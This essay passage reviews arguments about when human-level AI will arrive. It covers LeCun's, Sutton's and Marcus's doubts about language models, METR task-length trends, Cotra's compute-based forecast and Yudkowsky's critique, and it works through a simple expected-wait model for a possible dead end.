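Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has two main arguments. The first is that errors accumulate. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and if each piece has a probability *e* of introducing an error the answer can't recover from, the chance that *n* pieces all avoid such an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces succeeds 37 percent of the time and one of 10,000 pieces almost never does. The second argument starts from his estimate that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about two million bytes a second through the eyes. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language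 model. He concludes that most of what people know about the physical world comes from watching it, and he wants networks that learn from video to predict, in abstract terms, what will happen next.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called language models a dead end, although many readers had taken his essay *The Bitter Lesson* as an argument for them. He objects that a language model learns what people would say, so it has no goal of its own and no way to find out from the world whether it was right. He suggested that human text is one more form of built-in human knowledge, and that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake it. Marcus still objects that networks alone are unreliable with anything far from their training data.

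Many AI researchers share at least part of this doubt. In a survey of 475 people, published in 2025 by a panel on the future of AI research that the president of the AAAI convened, 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce human-level AI. The question was only about scaling up current approaches, so someone who expects language models to succeed with one important addition would also answer "unlikely". LeCun's preferred successor would itself be a neural network trained by gradient descent, so a forecaster who counts neural networks as a single approach would treat its success as a continuation of that approach.

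Those who expect the current approach to succeed rely mostly on measurements. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and reports the length at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) reports that the leading models had progressed from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take hours, and were close to a full day. It also reports that most scaling laws have held since 2020.

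METR's measure can also be used to test LeCun's formula. If each step of a task carries the same risk of failure, *e*, a model succeeds half the time on tasks of about 0.69/*e* steps, so doubling that length requires halving *e*. The formula therefore sets no limit on task length unless *e* stops falling, and so far it has kept falling, perhaps because models now check and correct their own work. But the formula also supports Marcus. On the same assumption, a model that completes half of eight-hour tasks completes 80 percent of tasks that take two and a half hours, and reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about seven minutes. In addition, most of METR's tasks are in software, where a computer can check the answer.

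Sutton's objection has lost some force for the same reason. Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where the model gets feedback on whether its answers are correct. His objection still applies to tasks whose results can't be checked quickly, and to models in use, whose weights normally stay fixed.

Both sides have made predictions that outsiders can check.

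| Prediction | Due | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: no model trained on text will learn that an object moves when someone pushes the table under it | – | Wrong for written questions within about a year |
| LeCun, 2025: nobody will use current language models as the central part of an AI system | 2028 to 2030 | Open |
| Marcus, 2022: no AI will manage three of five tasks he listed | 2029 | Open |
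| Sutton, 2025: systems that learn from experience will overtake language models | No date | Open |
| Extrapolation of METR's measure: tasks that take a person a working month | About August 2027 | Open |

LeCun could reply to the first entry that answering a question about a table is different from understanding tables. That is reasonable, but he would then need to say what a model without that understanding couldn't do. Marcus's list is a better test because it is specific. The tasks are to follow the plot of a film, do the same for a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of faultless code from a plain description, and turn any published proof into a form a computer can check. AI may manage the last of these first, since one of the systems in Georgiev and colleagues' study already did it for a single proof. The date for METR's measure assumes eight hours in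 February 2026 and a doubling every four months. Getting from 8 hours to 167 takes 4.4 doublings, or about 18 months. With a doubling every seven months, it would take until the autumn of 2028.

### Forecasts from computing power, and changes of approach

The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network as capable as a human brain, and when somebody could afford it. *Biological Anchors*, a review of the report, gives her odds for AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did: 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

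Yudkowsky objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that such a date depends on three things, and that forecasters can plot only one of them:

- the computing power available, which follows a fairly regular curve;
- how much researchers know about building AI, which nobody knows how to measure;
- how much computing power AI needs at each level of that knowledge, about which almost nothing is known.

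His example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match the brain's ten trillion operations a second by about 2010, and that human-level AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with them because nobody knew then what to run on them.

In discussing genetic algorithms, Yudkowsky also describes a forecast from about 2006. Somebody added up all the computation in the brains of humanity's ancestors, got roughly 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AI was very far away. Yudkowsky thought at the time that the figure was absurdly high, because it was the amount of computation needed by the most wasteful method anyone could name. He admits that he could not have predicted that gradient descent would be the method that needed less. He thinks a forecaster can know that the estimate will fall as knowledge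 accumulates without knowing which method will make it fall.

Cotra had already argued that by the time her expensive route becomes affordable, somebody will take either that route or a cheaper one, so a change of approach should mostly bring the date forward. Her argument holds only if the expensive route leads to the goal, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that scaling up GPT-3's design would level off at about what people then expected of GPT-4. Later models went well beyond GPT-4, but their developers had also added reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning, so they are not a clean test of his suspicion.

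People who extrapolate trends reply that a trend can continue through a change of method. The price of computation kept falling as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced individual transistors. For AI, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds only two changes in the trends, faster growth in training runs from about 2010 and faster growth in task length from about 2024, when models began to use more computation for each answer. Alexander does not count the second as the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. Mixture of experts, which Yudkowsky mentioned in 2021 as a technique that might or might not matter, has since become common in large language models, but as an improvement to the existing approach.

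Alexander now thinks Cotra's date is too late, for a different reason. She and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, expected "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year. A 2025 review by John Crox, based on data from the research group Epoch, put the actual growth at 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithms, whose efficiency tripled each year, while Cotra had assumed it would grow about 1.3-fold. Her main source had measured the yearly fall in the computation needed to match AlexNet, which was by then an old and fairly easy target. Efficiency improves faster on harder targets.

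In the forecast, effective compute grows by about twelve powers of ten. At 3.6-fold a year, this takes 12 / log₁₀ 3.6, or about 22 years. At 10.7-fold, it takes about 12 years. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

This defends the method well but only partly answers Yudkowsky. He had predicted that somebody would one day look back and say that everything had happened on trend, and that nobody could tell beforehand which trend it would be. Cotra took her figure for algorithms mainly from a trend that turned out to be the wrong one, and she had said that she spent the least time on that part of her model. The measurements since 2020 also cover six years in which one approach led throughout, so they are little evidence of what happens to a trend when the leading approach stalls.

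Yudkowsky argued that human-level AI would come well before 2050, because either deep learning would get there quickly or researchers would find something better in the meantime. Alexander thinks events have so far supported this. But deep learning could also stall and its successor could take a long time to appear, as happened after perceptrons, and forecasters should give that possibility some weight.

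### Putting a possible dead end into a forecast

Suppose that the current approach has a probability *p* of reaching human-level AI, and that it takes 8 years if it does. Otherwise it stalls after 5 years. Researchers then need 10 years to find a successor and 8 more to develop it, which makes 23 years. The mean wait is

*p* × 8 + (1 − *p*) × (5 + 10 + 8)

With *p* = 0.6 this gives 4.8 + 9.2 = 14 years, and with *p* = 0.3 it gives 2.4 + 16.1 = 18.5 years. Each decrease of 0.1 in *p* adds 1.5 years.

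The mean and the median both summarize this forecast poorly. Counting from 2026, AI arrives in either 2034 or 2049, so the mean of 2040 is a date when it arrives under neither outcome. The median jumps from 8 years to 23 as *p* drops below one half. Stating both dates and the odds is more informative.

The example also shows why honest forecasts can swing so much. After five years, the forecaster with *p* = 0.6 expects to wait another 9 years. That expected wait then rises to 18 years if the approach stalls, or falls to 3 if it doesn't. This could partly explain the large swings on Metaculus, a forecasting site where the expected date for one version of general AI moved more than twenty years earlier after GPT-3 and then moved later again. Alexander found, however, that the forecasters themselves often could not explain these swings.

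The calculation assumes that nobody looks for a successor until the current approach has stalled. Yudkowsky describes researchers as always looking for a cheaper route, which suggests that the search starts earlier, and LeCun and Sutton are already working on alternatives. If the search starts now and still takes 10 years, the successor is ready after 18 years instead of 23. The mean falls to 12 years for *p* = 0.6 and to 15 for *p* = 0.3. If the search takes 15 years because nearly all the money and students are following the leading approach, starting early saves no time.

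Two other assumptions matter at least as much. In the case histories, absorption was more common than a dead end, and a successor that keeps most of the current approach should arrive sooner. Suppose such a successor arrives in half the cases where the approach stalls, 7 years after the stall. The successor might also fail, which would lengthen the wait. Suppose each successor has an even chance of working and otherwise stalls after 5 years, so that the search begins again. If *W* is the mean wait from the start of a search, then *W* = 10 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (5 + *W*), which gives *W* = 33 years.

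| Assumption | Mean wait, *p* = 0.6 | Mean wait, *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Search starts after the stall | 14 | 18.5 |
| Search starts now | 12 | 15 |
| Half of stalls lead to absorption | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| Each successor has an even chance | 20 | 29 |

All these lengths of time are invented, and the history of AI offers too few cases to estimate them well. *p* is no easier to estimate. The 24 percent figure from the AAAI survey can't be used as its value, because the survey measured how likely people thought success was, and only for scaling.

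But the results of the checkable predictions can change *p*. Suppose a forecaster thinks that METR's measure will reach a working month by the end of 2027 with probability 0.8 if the current approach will succeed, and 0.4 if it will stall later. Starting from *p* = 0.6, reaching a month by then raises *p* to 0.75, and missing it lowers *p* to 0.33. The mean wait, measured from today, becomes 11.75 years in the first case and 18 in the second. Reaching a month changes the forecast less than missing it does because, as Dreyfus pointed out, an approach that will stall can also do well for a while.
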